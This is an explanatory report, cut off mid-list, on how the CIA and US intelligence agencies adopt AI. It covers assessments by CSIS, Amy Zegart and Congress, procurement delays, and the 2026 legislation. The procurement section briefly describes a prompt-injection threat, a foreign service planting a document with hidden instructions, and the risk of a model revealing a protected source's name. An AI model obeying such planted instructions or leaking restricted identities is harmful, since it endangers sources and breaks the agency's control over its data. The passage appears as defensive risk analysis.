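# Outside assessments of how the CIA and US intelligence agencies adopt AI

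## The CIA's use of AI and open-source data, and who assesses it

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the foreign intelligence service of the United States. It recruits and runs human sources abroad, carries out covert action, and writes assessments of other countries for the president and other officials. Since about 2015, academics, think tanks and members of Congress have argued over how quickly the agency adopts artificial intelligence (AI) and how well it uses the enormous amount of information that anyone can now find or buy. Most of the evidence that would settle the argument is classified, so the debate relies on speeches, interviews, a few published figures and the memories of former officers. It therefore matters a great deal who produced each piece of evidence.

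The CIA was founded in 1947 and is one of 18 government organizations that make up the intelligence community (IC). Some of the others have narrower jobs. The National Security Agency, for instance, intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite images. A Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the community but does not run the CIA day to day. Many outside assessments cover the community as a whole, and their findings may not hold for the CIA in particular.

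### Collecting, analyzing and open sources

The CIA divides its two main jobs between two directorates. The Directorate of Operations secretly collects intelligence from human sources. The Directorate of Analysis produces "all-source" analysis, which draws on all available information, whether from a spy, a satellite or a newspaper.

*AI and Expertise*, which a counterintelligence analyst wrote for the CIA's own journal under the pen name Martin, explains the difference between collection and analysis in terms of the senses. Collection gathers what policymakers and military planners can't see or hear for themselves. A case officer recruits someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations, and a satellite photographs an enemy's missiles. Analysis, or "sense-making", means working out what the source's story and the photograph mean together and how far to trust each. AI can help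 with both jobs, but the risks differ. A linguist can check a machine translation against the original, but it is much harder to check a machine's judgment about what a foreign leader intends, and the president reads judgments of that kind.

Much of the raw material is public. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from sources such as news, social media and public records. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Soviet government had agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and sensed that diplomatic channels might be slow, so it broadcast its message in Russian over Radio Moscow. The CIA unit that monitored foreign broadcasts picked up the transmission with British help, translated it and delivered it to the White House. Anyone with a good radio and some Russian could have received and translated the message. The unit's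 successor, the Open Source Enterprise, follows foreign social and digital media and uses AI to sort through it. The CIA also leads the rest of the intelligence community in open-source methods.

Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy. For example, apps gather phone location records and brokers sell them. A buyer could use them to pick out the phones that spend every working day inside a foreign defense ministry and every night at a particular address. Nobody broadcast those movements as Moscow broadcast its message, and the records may include Americans as well. In ordinary usage, though, "open-source" often covers both public and commercially available data. When Fortune (2024) described a ChatGPT-like application at the CIA that draws on open-source data, it defined the term as unclassified, public or commercially available.

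On October 1, 2015, the CIA launched the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), its fifth directorate and the first new one in more than 50 years. *CIA hits the accelerator pedal for digital innovation* (Miller, 2015) describes the launch as part of a major agency-wide reorganization. The DDI combined IT, data, AI, cyber collection, cyber defense and open-source intelligence, several of which had developed in separate directorates. The reorganization also created mission centers, where analysts, operators and technical staff work together on one region or problem. In 2026 the CIA turned the DDI into the Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS), which has no offensive cyber or open-source duties.

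### What the CIA says it does with AI

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the most detailed recent public account of the agency's AI use on April 9, 2026. He spoke at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

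Ellis expected the planned "coworkers" to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years, and described them as a kind of classified generative AI. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis) and flag trends for a person to look into. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Within a decade, though, the CIA expects to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of AI agents. Politico's report of the speech, which Simple News Channel (2026) reposted, quotes Ellis promising that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", but does not specify which decisions count as key.

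Accounts differ on how much of the AI-generated report a person wrote. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further. But SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary of the event, called it the CIA's first "AI-assisted" report. An analyst who asks a model for a first draft and then rewrites it has produced an AI-assisted report, which was ordinary office practice by 2026. Going from raw intelligence to finished text with nobody involved would be a much bigger step. None of Politico, Defense One or SCSP gives the report's subject, or says whether any policymaker read it or how it compared with an analyst's work. The safest reading is that AI generated at least a substantial part of one report.

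Ellis also said in the speech that the CIA had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting. The reports cover technology abroad, such as semiconductors and cloud computing. Analysts could have written all of them without AI, so the doubling doesn't show that the CIA used more AI.

Before 2026, the CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI* had already described using AI to sort mixtures of open-source and clandestine material, though it said the agency could not share many details. In 2025 Lakshmi Raman, then director of the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, called AI "a strategic necessity" in a speech covered by Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). Political pressure to adopt AI has since increased. Ellis presented the agency's embrace of AI as a response to the White House's push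 for rapid adoption, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and the intelligence community. An official who announces a large number of AI projects in that climate is also showing the White House that the agency is responding to its push.

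The CIA depends on private companies for much of this technology. Before the speech, the AI company Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply chain risk. Without naming Anthropic, Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that the agency would spread its business across several suppliers.

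CIA Director John Ratcliffe returned to some of the same topics on June 30, 2026. The published text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), refers to "widespread adoption of AI" and says that good intelligence will always need human judgment. Ratcliffe gave several figures on how fast the agency now buys technology under a new acquisition framework, but none on how many officers use AI or what they use it for.

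### What a count of projects measures

People still cite a figure that predates the 300 projects. In September 2017 Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told an industry conference in Washington that the agency had 137 pilot projects directly related to AI. Nextgov's *What the CIA's Tech Director Wants from AI* (2017) reported the remark and described "experiments" ranging from automatically tagging objects in video to predicting events such as a North Korean missile launch.

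Most later versions of the figure appear to come from that one statement. In April 2018 CNN (2018), covering another speech by Meyerriecks, reported that the CIA had been pursuing nearly 140 AI projects "as of six months ago", which would be autumn 2017. In November 2019 the Congressional Research Service (2019), which prepares background reports for members of Congress, wrote that the CIA "has around 140 projects in development", citing only a press report of the 2017 remarks. It thus presented a two-year-old count of pilots as a current count of projects in development. The three reports very probably repeat one number, so they cannot show that the number of projects held steady between 2017 and 2019.

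Meyerriecks's figure of 137 and Ellis's figure of 300, given eight years apart, do not show that the CIA's AI work more than doubled. Meyerriecks was counting pilots. Ellis was counting projects that the CIA "tested" according to Politico, "had" according to Defense One and is "managing" according to SCSP. A project that failed its test in March 2025 would count as tested, but perhaps not as one the agency is managing. The CIA has not published a definition of a project for either figure, so two people trying out a translation model for a month might count as one project, and so might a search tool that every analyst uses daily. If the CIA merged 20 small experiments into one good system, its count would fall even if its use of AI rose.

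Even a well-defined count would measure activity rather than use. Defense Daily's report on the same 2017 conference gave the figure of 137 pilots, but it also included Meyerriecks's explanation that the CIA was not ready to use AI to help with decision-making, because nobody could say why the systems produced the outputs they did. Meyerriecks said that the evidence in the president's daily briefing has to connect to its conclusions, and that "we can't go to leadership" with a recommendation that nobody understands.

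It is not clear from Ellis's speech whether the CIA has since met that condition. Meyerriecks wanted to know how a system had reached its answer, while Ellis promised that a human would make the key decisions. These safeguards differ because a person can approve a fluent draft without knowing why the model produced one conclusion rather than another. Speakers at the SCSP event also raised this danger, which they called automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine because it sounds confident.

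An agency can use a tool without benefiting from it. CNN reported that in one of the projects from the 2017 count, a small team had combined unclassified overhead and street-level images with machine learning to map the surveillance cameras in a foreign capital that the CIA could not easily enter. Such a map could help officers avoid the cameras. To judge whether the project succeeded, an assessor would need to know how many cameras the map missed, how quickly it went out of date and whether any officer planned a route with it. Useful measures for the "coworkers" would be the share of analysts who use one every week, the time it saves them after they have corrected its mistakes, and the accuracy of their judgments with and without it.

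### Who assesses the agency, and what they can see

Government commissions, legislators, private studies and international task forces have made "hundreds of thoughtful recommendations" on AI and national security, according to American University Washington College of Law. The people who write them differ widely in what they can see inside the CIA.

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the best view of any outsiders. Their members can receive classified briefings, examine the agency's secret budget and question its officers behind closed doors. If the CIA keeps a list of which AI projects reached analysts and which it dropped, the committees are well placed to ask for it. But they publish little of what they learn. The public mostly sees the Intelligence Authorization Act, which authorizes funds and sets rules for the agencies each year, along with unclassified committee reports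 and an occasional open hearing. Readers can guess from a new rule in the act that the committees saw a problem, but they usually can't tell how big it was or what evidence persuaded the committees.

Auditors work from records, so speeches are less likely to sway them. The CIA's inspector general works inside the agency, has access to classified files, and reports to the director and the congressional intelligence committees. Much of what the office writes stays secret. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, publishes a large part of its work, but the CIA has historically given it far less access than most departments do. An audit could in principle show how many pilots went into regular service, what they cost and whether anyone measured the results, none of which can be learned from a count of projects.

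Think tanks and academics have no right to see classified material, so they rely on interviews, public documents and, very often, the experience of former agency employees. The works that come up most often in this debate are the reports of a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), a book by the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart. Interviews can reveal things that budget documents would not, such as why an analyst stopped using a tool. But the people who agree to talk are not a random sample, and former officials describe the agency as it was when they left.

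Some of the experts also have a commercial interest in the subject. Brandon Daniels, chief executive of the supply-chain software company Exiger, argued at the SCSP event where Ellis spoke that the government should pay more attention to the return on open-source intelligence. The host's summary gives the example that AI-driven tracking of illicit goods could bring in a billion dollars a month. That estimate could be right, but it needs support from someone without a stake in it.

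Criticism also comes from people with inside experience, sometimes on the CIA's own website. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence community could "find itself obsolete before it knows it". Few professors have such firsthand knowledge of the work. But former officers must submit what they write about intelligence to the agency for review before they publish it, so the details readers would need to check such a warning are the ones most likely to be missing. Historians may eventually see more of the detail, but under the government's usual 25-year rule, records of the 2017 pilots would come up for declassification in about 2042, and the CIA can ask to keep some of them closed for longer.

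## Why the agencies adapt slowly, according to CSIS and Amy Zegart

In January 2021 a CSIS task force concluded that the intelligence agencies' own culture was the main obstacle to their adopting new technology, and it proposed to change that culture mostly from the inside. Amy Zegart also thinks the problem is not mainly technical, but she attributes it to the agencies being built around secrets, and she wants the government to create a new agency for unclassified information. Zegart was one of the task force's twelve commissioners, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

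### What the task force expected of AI

In 2020, the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force studied intelligence work from collection to analysis to delivery. It began in April with CSIS's *The Intelligence Edge*, a short paper that listed hopes for AI and several hurdles. Agencies took years to buy technology that companies replaced within months. They stored data separately and labeled it differently, so a model could not easily learn from all of it. Analysts also might not trust an answer if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind it. The task force did not yet rank these hurdles.

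The July paper, CSIS's *The Collection Edge*, dealt with gathering intelligence. Software could choose which satellite should photograph which site, detect unusual activity there, and transcribe and translate intercepted calls. It could also help with the CIA's central job of recruiting people. An algorithm might search public data for possible sources, then reconstruct a candidate's daily routine to check that they had access to the information the agency wanted. But foreign services can use the same tools. Cameras and biometric systems make it harder for a case officer to meet a source unnoticed, and one participant warned of a "vanishingly short shelf-life of secrets".

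In October the CSIS task force turned to analysis with *The Analytic Edge*, which describes an analyst of 2020 with several message queues, hand-made spreadsheets and no way to combine them. AI could summarize the queues, recommend reports based on what the analyst had read before, and draft routine updates on a conflict. It could also look for evidence against the analyst's own conclusion, which people are bad at doing themselves. The task force thought AI was good at working out what was happening and much weaker at explaining why. Software might show that protests had spread to three more cities, but someone who knew the country would have to explain why the government had held back its police.

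That division was based on the software of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the task force expected it to shift. The "coworkers" that Ellis announced in 2026 are supposed to help draft key judgments, which often depend on understanding why events happen.

The final report in January 2021 also suggested ways to deliver intelligence to officials. Software could tailor reports to each official, and analysts could comment on breaking events over secure live video. But to tailor reports well, the agencies would have to record what officials read and how they respond, and the task force recognized that officials would want that information kept confidential.

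### Why it ranked culture first

In October, the CSIS task force wrote that analysts were "perhaps the greatest barrier". By January, in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), it had extended this criticism to the whole intelligence community and called culture the primary obstacle. It described officers who were attached to traditional methods, trusted classified reports over public ones and avoided risk when choosing technology.

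Incentives are part of the reason. A manager typically stays in a post for two or three years, but an AI project can take longer to produce results, so the manager who starts one takes on the burden and may leave the benefit to a successor. An analyst who spends a month learning a new tool loses a month of work on the country he or she covers. Data scientists often worked apart from the officers they were supposed to help and had no clear route to senior jobs.

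The task force based its ranking on dozens of interviews and briefings. Interviews can identify obstacles, but they are a poor way to measure how much delay each one causes. Some of what the task force called culture may also be good judgment. It conceded that an intercepted message or a human source may be the only way to learn what a foreign leader plans, and that analysts had received too many tools that did not suit their work. To distinguish resistance to change from reasonable rejection of a bad tool, an agency would have to give analysts a tool that demonstrably improved their work and see whether they still refused it.

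During the Covid-19 pandemic, officers suddenly had to do more of their work remotely and on unclassified systems. CSIS took their adjustment as proof that the agencies could be agile when they had to be. If these habits changed that quickly under pressure, they may have come more from ordinary incentives than from the agencies' character.

The task force also cited two purchasing delays. One software firm said it waited 10 months between winning a contract and getting on it, and another said 2.5 years passed between the statement of requirements and the first delivery. Both firms are unnamed and were describing their own cases, so neither figure is an average for the intelligence community.

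The task force addressed most of its more than 100 recommendations to people already running the system. It wanted the DNI to launch an innovation initiative under the principal deputy, set up an advisory board that included technology and venture-capital leaders, and ask Congress for a flexible, multiyear investment fund. It proposed extra pay for officers who use scientific and technical skills. It also wanted contracting and security staff to get digital training before analysts, because they often decide whether an agency can use a tool.

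The task force also recommended that agencies, especially the CIA and the National Security Agency, aim to double the number of posts devoted to collecting on foreign emerging technology by 2023. Ellis said in 2026 that the CIA had doubled its technology-related reporting, which suggests that the agency moved in the same direction. But he was counting reports rather than posts, so his statement doesn't show that the CIA met the target.

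### How independent the task force was

The task force's first co-chairs were Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former principal deputy DNI, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. Haines left the task force at the end of July 2020 and became DNI in January 2021, the month it published its advice to "the new director". The report lists a former post in government, Congress or the military for every one of the twelve commissioners except Zegart. These people knew the agencies far better than most outsiders. But several had helped run them during the years in question, and blaming "culture" is easier on former leaders than listing the decisions they got wrong. To its credit, the task force said that change had to start at the top.

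Four organizations funded the task force: Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor; Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for national security; Redhorse; and TRSS. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Palantir were among the companies that briefed it. Companies like these would benefit from several of the task force's recommendations, including faster contracts, software by subscription and more direct contact between suppliers and intelligence officers.

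CSIS disclosed the sponsors, and there is no public evidence that they dictated a finding. The more likely problem is that CSIS heard a lot from sellers about good tools that agencies fail to adopt, and less about tools that agencies were right to reject. But CSIS also described analysts as overwhelmed and unimpressed by new "AI solutions," which does not serve vendors' interests. Claims like that deserve more trust than the advice that agencies take more risks when buying, which suits the sponsors.

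### Zegart on secrets and money

Zegart (2023), in *I Spy a Problem*, a chapter on intelligence budgets that followed her book, describes five pressures on the agencies: more threats, data, customers and competitors, and a greater need for speed. Competition is the most awkward of these for an agency that deals in secrets. Only governments used to be able to photograph a foreign missile site from space, but companies now sell such images. In 2020 Iran said that a small fire had broken out in an industrial shed. Within hours two researchers, David Albright and Fabian Hinz, working separately with only computers and the internet, identified the building as a centrifuge assembly facility at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. The next year researchers at a California institute used commercial images to find more than 200 new missile silos in China.

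A secret photograph of those silos is worth less once anyone can buy a similar one. Zegart says the agencies have been slow to accept this because their structures, careers and habits favor classified material. She says they still treat public information as a "second-class citizen", however useful it is.

In Zegart's account, secrets still matter. Images can show the silos but not what Chinese leaders intend to do with them. Amateurs also make mistakes. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users identified two innocent people as suspects. Openness can also make a crisis harder to settle. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Zegart suggests he might not have dared to make the deal if the public had been able to see satellite images.

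Zegart thinks money probably matters less to how well the agencies adapt than most people assume. They adapted badly to terrorism in the 1990s, when their budgets were shrinking, and they are adapting badly to new technology now, when their budgets are large. She reasons that the cause therefore probably lies in how the agencies are organized.

Zegart's spending figures cover the whole intelligence community. Spending fell by roughly 20 percent in the 1990s, then rose 49 percent, from about $60.4 billion in fiscal 2001 to $89.8 billion in fiscal 2022, both in 2022 dollars. The government published the 2022 total, but the 2001 figure is Zegart's estimate, since totals for most years before 2007 are secret. Her statement that budgets have "never been higher" can be true only without adjusting for inflation, because her chart shows a peak of $103.9 billion around 2010.

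The best evidence for her view comes from the September 11 attacks. By March 2000 the CIA knew the full names of two al-Qaeda operatives, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, and knew that al-Hazmi had entered the United States. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information. For well over a year nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI about them, largely because the CIA had never routinely watchlisted terrorists. When the FBI finally learned of them in August 2001, it gave the search to one of its 56 field offices, at the lowest priority, under an agent who had just finished his first year. The two men were living in San Diego under their real names. Zegart asks whether unlimited money would have changed any of this, and it probably would not have.

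But adding a name to a watchlist costs almost nothing, while adopting AI means paying for computing power and hiring people whom technology companies also want. George Tenet, who led the CIA from 1997, told the 9/11 Commission that the agency's budget had fallen by 18 percent in real terms during the 1990s and its workforce by 16 percent. He called the loss of people "devastating" and said that the National Security Agency had hired no new technologists during the greatest change in information technology of their lifetimes. Even if the cuts did not cause the watchlist failure, they plainly held back the agencies' technology.

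Money could still be a cause even though the agencies adapted slowly in both lean and rich years, because too little money and too much can each do harm. Zegart's account of the years after 2001 suggests that where the money went mattered a great deal. The new money went heavily into counterterrorism, where she thinks it did a lot of good, but it also shaped the agencies around al-Qaeda just as China and new technology were becoming the bigger problems. A more modest version of her claim holds up better, that a bigger budget won't help much if agencies spend it on what they already value. To go further, researchers would need to know what each agency spends on each activity, but that information is classified, and Zegart says that outside analysis of it is speculation.

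### A new agency or a better home

More pressure on the agencies won't be enough if they will always favor their own secrets, so Zegart proposes a nineteenth intelligence organization devoted to open sources. It would have its own budget, hiring power and say in decisions, all of which open-source work now lacks. Engineers could start without waiting months or years for a security clearance, and they could work in cities where many of them already live, such as Austin, San Francisco and Seattle. The new organization could also test commercial software on public data and pass on what worked to the agencies that handle secrets.

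The task force went part of the way with her. It found that no commissioner wanted to leave the government's main open-source unit inside a single directorate of the CIA. (The CIA removed open-source work from that directorate in 2026.) CSIS considered three new homes and found a drawback in each:

- An independent agency would have to start almost from scratch, and might still struggle in a community that prefers classified data.
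- The State Department already relies on unclassified information, but the unit would be cut off from the daily work of the intelligence agencies.
- The DNI's office could serve every agency equally, but its job is to coordinate, not to run a large collection and analysis center.

The commissioners could not agree. They recommended a study, an interim official to lead open-source work across the community, and unclassified offices near technology hubs, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area. Zegart has since publicly argued for the first option. The two sides want many of the same things, including easier hiring and closer ties to technology companies, but they disagree about whether an open-source unit can ever compete successfully for money and staff inside an organization that values secrets more.

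One objection is that a new agency would duplicate existing work. Zegart replies that decades of trying to improve open-source work inside the secret agencies have not fixed its low status. The task force's worry about an independent agency is harder to answer, because Zegart's agency would probably improve the supply of open-source intelligence more than the demand for it. For example, an Iran analyst at the CIA might trust an intercepted call more than a commercial satellite image. A new agency could send the analyst more and better images, but it couldn't make the analyst use them, and the analyst's promotion would still depend on CIA managers.

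### The dispute in Congress

SCSP, which later hosted Ellis's speech, joined the dispute with its own proposal in 2024. In 2025 its Action Program backed a set of House measures that would have worked through the existing agencies. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contained eleven sections on open-source intelligence, including provisions on training, budgets, audits of data spending and the deletion of information agencies had incidentally collected on Americans. The measures would also have required each agency to appoint a senior official to manage its open-source work.

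Even these measures met resistance, according to Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* (2025). Brandon McKee of the Action Program, who argued that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would benefit greatly from the measures, said it wanted an exemption. An unnamed Senate aide said that the Defense Department as a whole and some other parts of the intelligence community opposed them. Supporters included a professional association of open-source officers, a former deputy director of the CIA's open-source center, and companies such as Babel Street that sell intelligence based on public or commercial data and stood to gain if agencies bought more of it.

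The opponents did not publicly explain their resistance. Defense One suggested that they might fear losing control of missions, budgets or legal powers. If so, their resistance supports Zegart's view that existing agencies protect their territory. It also suggests that they would fight hard against a new agency that competed with them for money.

Privacy advocates and some lawmakers complain instead that, by buying commercial data, an agency can learn things about Americans that it might otherwise need a warrant to find out. The DNI's office issued rules on commercial data in 2024 but did not require warrants. The House bill's deletion rule would have offered weaker protection than a warrant, because it would have applied only after the agency had the data.

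The House and Senate committees then negotiated a final version, which became part of the annual defense authorization act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. It left out the House's open-source reforms, Federal News Network reported in *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). On July 20, 2026, the House committee tried again and approved a fiscal 2027 bill with several provisions on open-source intelligence. In its summary of the bill, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said it wanted less duplication, better sharing and a review of services that agencies could use in common.

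The bill would also require the DNI to tell Congress how much the agencies spend on open-source intelligence and how many full-time staff work on it. Legislators could then check whether open-source work really gets second-class treatment in funding and staffing. But the picture may be incomplete because, according to the bill, a significant amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents that the committees receive, Federal News Network reported.

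### The November 2026 breach

On November 24, 2026, news broke that hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and the DNI's office use to analyze open-source intelligence. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quoted an unnamed source who said the hack had not affected classified networks and no other systems were at risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, also cited an unnamed person, who said classified systems were unaffected and the disruption was over. The CIA declined to comment to Starks.

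Public information can become sensitive once an intelligence agency searches it. Anyone can buy a satellite image of a port, but a foreign government would learn something from seeing that CIA analysts had looked up the same port 40 times in a week. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such searches could reveal American priorities and blind spots. He added that open-source systems are hard to protect because they must stay connected to the internet.

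This is a problem for both reform plans, since CSIS and Zegart each want more intelligence work done on unclassified systems. The hackers got into a system that existing agencies were using, so the breach does not show that a separate agency would be less safe. Such an agency could make security a priority from the start, but it would also hold a much larger share of the government's open-source searches, so a break-in could reveal more.

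## Slow procurement and what Congress has done about it

Besides the cultural problems CSIS blamed and the structural ones Zegart blamed, CIA officers who want a new tool have to wait while the agency buys it and approves it for use. In a June 2026 speech at the Amazon Web Services Summit, Director John Ratcliffe said that before he took office in January 2025, buying new technology "at the enterprise level" took up to 24 months on average, according to the CIA's text of the speech. A security assessment then took at least nine more months. Members of Congress had complained about slow buying years earlier, and Congress has since told the agencies to adopt AI faster and to check it more carefully.

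### From a request to a working tool

The CIA does not publish its full buying procedure, but its announcements and general federal practice show the main steps. For example, analysts who cover Iran might want a commercial AI program to translate and summarize reports in Persian.

Purchases start with a requirement, a written statement of what the program must do, for how many people and on which network. This guards against buying something because a salesperson gave a good demonstration. But someone also has to find the money, and a very detailed requirement may describe a product that the company no longer sells by the time the CIA is ready to buy it.

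Next the CIA vets the vendor, checking who owns the company, where its code comes from and whether a foreign government could pressure it. A hostile intelligence service that can't break into the CIA directly might get in through a small supplier. Ownership can be slow to trace when a startup has raised money from several foreign funds, and CIA offices repeat the work if each vets the same company separately.

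Besides setting the price, a contract for an AI program should settle whether the company may train its models on analysts' queries and what happens if it changes its terms of use. Contracting is hard for newcomers. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, a 2020 study of innovation in the agencies, a supplier has to understand federal contracts and export controls, pass background checks and, for some work, employ people with high-level clearances. A startup with 15 employees may have no cleared engineers and, unlike a large contractor, no department to handle these requirements.

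Security specialists then test the program. Any software can leak data or give hackers a way in, but AI adds other risks. A foreign service could plant a document containing hidden instructions that the model follows. A model with access to many files could also reveal to an analyst the name of a source that only a few officers are allowed to know. Testing takes time, and a new version of the model may need another test.

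Finally, an official grants the authority to operate, the approval that software needs before it may run on an agency's networks. No test finds every flaw, so the official accepts the remaining risk. Officials have an incentive to delay, because whoever signed will have to answer for it if the program leaks, while few people will complain about a request for one more test.

By Ratcliffe's figures, analysts who requested a program in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, would have waited until January 2025 for the purchase and until October 2025 to receive the program, a total of 33 months. Ratcliffe said the whole process often took three years or more, so some assessments probably ran well past nine months.

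By these figures, buying took up nearly three-quarters of the 33 months, so the analysts would have waited two years even without the security assessment. But the figures are rough, because Ratcliffe gave an upper limit for buying and a lower limit for the assessment, and did not say how many purchases he was averaging. He also had a reason to make the old process look bad, since he was describing the agency under earlier directors. Still, his total is close to the 2.5 years that one unnamed software firm reported to CSIS.

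### Congress on the agencies and on itself

A subcommittee chaired by Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, spent 18 months on the House study. Its diagnosis came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told Congress in 2018 that the Pentagon had plenty of innovation but was bad at adopting it.

Much of the subcommittee's evidence on software also came from the Pentagon. The subcommittee acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had the same trouble only "to a lesser extent", partly because the National Security Agency has always written a lot of its own code. It also noted that the agencies rarely buy anything like an aircraft carrier. The Pentagon's procurement budget for fiscal 2020, about $140 billion, was nearly double the whole intelligence budget.

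Adoption is hard to measure. The subcommittee reported that nearly 70 percent of investments by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that the agencies fund to invest in startups, had produced something that its intelligence customers tested in the field. That is a good record for an investor in young companies, but a field test comes well before regular use, and the subcommittee did not say how many of these products officers went on to use every day.

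Agencies already had some faster options, such as "other transaction authority", a flexible kind of contract that dates from the space race. Their lawyers and contracting staff often avoided it because they knew traditional contracts better. The subcommittee asked for a yearly report on how often each agency used this authority.

Under the heading "Congress, Heal Thyself", the subcommittee also blamed Congress itself, which gives agencies some money that expires at the end of the fiscal year and separates funds by purpose. If the CIA paid for a trial of the Persian program with research money, it would need a different kind of money, perhaps from the next year's budget, to keep the program running afterward. A program that its vendor improves every month doesn't fit neatly into either category.

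Congress also tends to rebuke agencies publicly for failed projects without asking whether the failure came from carelessness or a reasonable experiment. An official who has watched a colleague be rebuked at a hearing will want more certainty before buying anything. The subcommittee suggested multiyear funds that agencies could move to new needs. It admitted that agencies had mismanaged similar funds, which critics call "slush funds", and proposed strict rules on notifying Congress and getting its approval. Those rules would reduce the abuse, but following them would use up some of the time the funds save.

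The Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2020) said the full committee had included the recommendations in its authorization bill. More than four years later, though, the CIA could still take two years to buy enterprise technology, if Ratcliffe's account is right.

### The fiscal 2026 act

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act as part of the annual defense act on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. That was 11 weeks into the fiscal year.

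AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the main AI section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Several of its rules could speed up adoption. Each agency gets a chief AI officer. The community's chief information officer has a year to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change, and agencies must then adopt policies to share the code and the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. If another agency already had a good Persian translation model, the CIA might not have to buy one. But Section 6602 does not require the CIA to accept the other agency's security approval, so sharing could avoid the 24 months of buying but still leave the nine months of assessment.

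The section also requires every agency to track how well its AI works and whether it is safe, fair and lawful. The chief information officer must supply model contract terms that favor products able to work with one another and reduce dependence on any vendor's proprietary information. Those terms would help with Ellis's complaint about a single company limiting what the CIA can do. They could also slow purchases, because a company with the best AI model has little reason to accept terms that make it easier to replace.

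The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which both intelligence committees negotiated, went into more detail, saying that agencies should test AI in real-world conditions, keep monitoring it after they award the contract, and decide in advance what would make them retrain or retire it. They should also try to examine a system's training data and weights before buying it. Leading AI companies guard both as trade secrets, so the CIA may have to choose between a strong model it cannot fully inspect and a weaker one it can. The committees left room for this choice by phrasing the inspection advice as their "sense" rather than an order.

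The act also addresses the lack of good measures of AI use. Section 6621 (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the CIA and five other intelligence bodies each to set metrics for the adoption, integration and "operational impact" of emerging technology within 270 days, by mid-September 2026. They must brief Congress on the results by December 18, 2026. Legislators would learn far more from a measure of operational impact than from a count of 300 projects. But each agency chooses its own metrics and reports its own success, and the section does not require any of them to publish the results. An agency could make its results look better by counting the officers who have access to an AI tool instead of those whose work has improved.

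### Two bills for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate committees have each written a bill for fiscal 2027, and the two differ most on who should coordinate technology across the agencies. The House bill would write the position of chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community into law. Avril Haines appointed one when she was Director of National Intelligence, but Federal News Network found it unclear whether anyone still held the job in 2026. The fiscal 2026 act told the chief information officer to work with the chief AI officer, and the new Senate bill would give the chief AI officer more duties. If the post is vacant, it is unclear who would carry out those duties.

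The House bill would also "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to the House Intelligence Committee. The committee gave no public figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the money would pay for a small trial or for access across an agency. Even Congress may struggle to track how the money is spent. Federal News Network reported that only one intelligence agency had ever received a clean financial audit, although the law has required yearly audited statements since 2014. The bill would require agencies to modernize the business systems they use to track spending.

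The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee approved in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3, would abolish the intelligence community's Chief Data Officer position and require the DNI to close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit within 90 days of enactment. Both changes are part of wider cuts to the DNI's office, and the committee gives no reason for them in its explanation of the section. If the Innovation Unit mostly added another layer between companies and the agencies, closing it might save time. Abolishing the data post is harder to justify, because in 2020 CSIS listed the agencies' incompatible data among the hurdles to AI.

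The same bill adds a good deal of supervision. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), it would require:

- reports to Congress on any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it
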